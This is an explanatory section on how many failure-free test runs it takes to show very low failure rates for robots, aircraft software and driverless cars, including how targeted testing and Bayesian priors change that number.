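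### Very low failure rates

One failure in a hundred may be acceptable for a robot that handles glasses, but a robot that lifts patients might be allowed to drop someone only once in a million lifts. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence would take about three million runs without a failure. *Physical AI* reports that AutoEval, a system that resets and scores its own tests, completed about 850 runs a day of opening and closing a drawer. At that pace, it would take three and a half days to rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, nearly a year for one in 100,000, and almost ten years for one in a million. AutoEval requires its automatic scorer to be more than 95% accurate, so scoring mistakes could far outnumber failures at any of these rates.

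Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the problem in 1993 for aircraft software, where the target for the most critical systems was one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. They also showed that if a system has run for a given time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about one half.

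Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the corresponding calculation for driverless cars in 2016. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death would raise the distance to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

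A large commercial fleet can reach the lower end of that range. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. Even with no deaths, that distance would only rule out a rate above 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human figure. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same distance gives far stronger evidence about them. The cars did not drive all those miles with the same policy, so pooling the miles also assumes that no software update made the cars more dangerous.

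Testing where failures are most likely can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose one floor in a thousand is wet, and a robot falls only on wet floors. After 59 runs on wet floors without a fall, the owner can be 95% confident that the robot falls on at most 5% of them, or in at most one of every 20,000 ordinary runs. Ordinary testing would take about 60,000 runs to show that. The calculation assumes that wet floors are that rare and that the robot never falls on dry ones. *Physical AI* describes programs that search a simulator for conditions in which a robot fails. They can find dangers that the owner hadn't thought of, but only those that the simulator represents.

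A prior can reduce the number of runs further. If the owner considers every failure rate equally likely before testing, Bayes' rule requires 2,994 clean runs for a failure rate of 0.1%, almost the same as the 2,995 from the frequentist calculation. The requirement falls more if the owner also gives some probability to the robot never failing and spreads the rest evenly over all failure rates. The table shows how many clean runs would then make the owner 95% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, and how often a robot that fails 1% of the time would pass.

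| Prior probability that the robot never fails | Clean runs needed | Chance that a robot with a 1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,994 | Below one in a trillion |
| 1% | 794 | 0.03% |
| 10% | 146 | 23% |
| 50% | 18 | 83% |

If the prior gives a 50% chance that the robot never fails, 18 runs without a failure are enough, instead of nearly 3,000. But this result depends almost entirely on the prior, and a robot with ten times the permitted failure rate would usually pass too. A single failure proves that the robot can fail, which removes the whole advantage and raises the requirement to about 4,740 runs.

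Evidence from demonstrations could supply such a prior. But if the model of the demonstrator were wrong, the prior would shorten the test that might have exposed the mistake. The robot that learned to lift glasses with a quick grip had a regret bound of zero and assigned almost all its probability to the wrong reward. If its owner had used those probabilities as a prior, they might have stopped testing before the first glass broke.
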